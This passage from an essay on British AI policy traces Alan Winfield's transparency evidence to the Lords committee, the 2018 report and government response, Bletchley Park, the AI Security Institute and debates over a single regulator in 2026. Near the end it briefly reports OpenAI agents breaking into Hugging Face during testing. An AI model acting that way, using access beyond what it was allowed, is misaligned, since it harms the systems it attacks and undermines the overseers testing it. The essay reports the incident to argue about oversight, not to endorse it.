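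Winfield took what he called "a very hard line" on transparency. He held that every decision should be explainable, the principle behind his IEEE standard, and was willing to keep deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, out of uses where a failure could cause serious harm. Viscount Ridley raised the example of AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players partly through a move nobody could explain. Winfield agreed that AlphaGo did not meet his requirement, but accepted that this mattered less in a game than in a medical diagnosis.

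Winfield also repeated his suggestion that AI research should need ethical approval, as medical research does. This could have done more to address Hawking's worry than anything else Winfield said that day, because a committee would review a dangerous project before anyone built the machine. But when Clement-Jones asked each witness for one recommendation, Winfield chose a watchdog instead.

The other witness, Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE Standards Association, came closer to Hawking's fear of a machine that knows better than the people who made it. He told the story of Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in a Soviet bunker one night in September 1983 and ignored the computers when they reported an American attack. Karachalios summed up Petrov's attitude as "We know better. We made you", and said that humanity had no future unless people could always say this to a machine.

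The peers published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. Several of their recommendations resemble what Winfield had told them. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) reproduces these recommendations.

| Winfield, October 2017 | The peers, April 2018 |
|---|---|
| People should always be able to find out why an AI made a decision | Full transparency may be impossible for some systems, but no AI should have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can explain its decisions |
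| The law should enforce standards for safety-critical systems | Regulators should be able to insist on more transparent AI in such cases, even if it is less powerful or accurate |
| Professional bodies should write the standards | A new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation should write guidance with the IEEE, the British Standards Institution and others |

This is the best evidence that anyone in the dispute influenced a parliamentary committee. The peers said they were relying on the evidence they had received. They had questioned Winfield in person, and they used the distinction between transparency and explanation that he and Karachalios had drawn for them. But they softened his "always" and noted that new European and British laws took a similar approach, and other witnesses may have asked for the same things.

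The UK Government softened the call for transparency further in its reply of June 2018. It agreed that transparency was important but warned that overemphasising it might deter development, and that achieving it could be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. The government treated this difficulty as a reason not to demand too much transparency, whereas Winfield had treated it as a reason to keep such systems out of hospitals and driverless cars until someone solved the problem.

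The peers had also observed that newspaper coverage of AI was occasionally sensationalist, as Winfield had complained for years. They advised ministers to leave the coverage alone and concentrate on earning public trust and explaining the risks. The government said it was working towards "a more constructive narrative around AI".

WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) called the government's reply to the peers "broadly supportive" and highlighted three new bodies: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an Office for AI, and an AI Council. The Centre was the closest of the three to the Commission that MPs had proposed in 2016, but that doesn't show that the government took the idea from them. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers said they took seriously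 the message in the peers' follow-up report that there was "no room for complacency".

### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, including safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. Winfield and his colleagues had been working on these four for years. The government did not propose to put the principles into law.

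Within months, ministers were also talking about the risk Hawking had warned of. In a speech that October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, mentioned superintelligence and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it. The following week he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain also created the AI Safety Institute to test such models.

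In the nine years since Hawking's BBC interview, ChatGPT had shown millions of people what language models could do, and Geoffrey Hinton had spoken out about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Hassabis, had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These events are more immediate explanations for Sunak's interest than anything Hawking said.

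Hawking's allies had a better claim to influence than Hawking himself. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised the public letter of March 2023 that asked companies to pause AI training, and Stuart Russell signed it. Winfield, the most prominent British sceptic of 2014, also signed it before ministers took up the long-term danger, though only out of worry about existing systems.

In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias, which was part of Winfield's agenda, but it did not move much closer to Hawking's.

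### The position in late 2026

In May 2026 an MP told the Commons that leading scientists and Nobel laureates were warning of existential risks from AI on a par with nuclear or biological threats. Westminster Brief reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, had just said the government was building expertise in the AI Security Institute, developing an industry that checks AI systems, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use" to make sure AI was developed responsibly.

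Regulation at the point of use means, roughly, that the medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and the financial regulator with AI in banking. This suits Winfield's view of AI as another engineered product. It probably works well for a program that reads X-rays, but it works much less well for a machine that does harm before anyone puts it to use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested, so no medical or financial regulator would have had a reason to look at them.

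The AI Security Institute examines models before release, but it has no legal power to make a company hand one over. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI, the usual term for such models.

A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in an announcement headed *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The call came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, but the committee's stated grounds were human rights, which are closer to the concerns of Winfield and Lawrence than to Hawking's. Winfield had told the Lords in 2017 that he wasn't sure whether Britain needed one watchdog or a separate one for each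 kind of machine.

The case of the agents at OpenAI strengthens the argument for a single regulator, since the agents belonged to no particular industry. A British regulator could hardly have supervised a test inside an American company, but if a law gave it the power, it could require any company that sells AI in Britain to report such an incident promptly.
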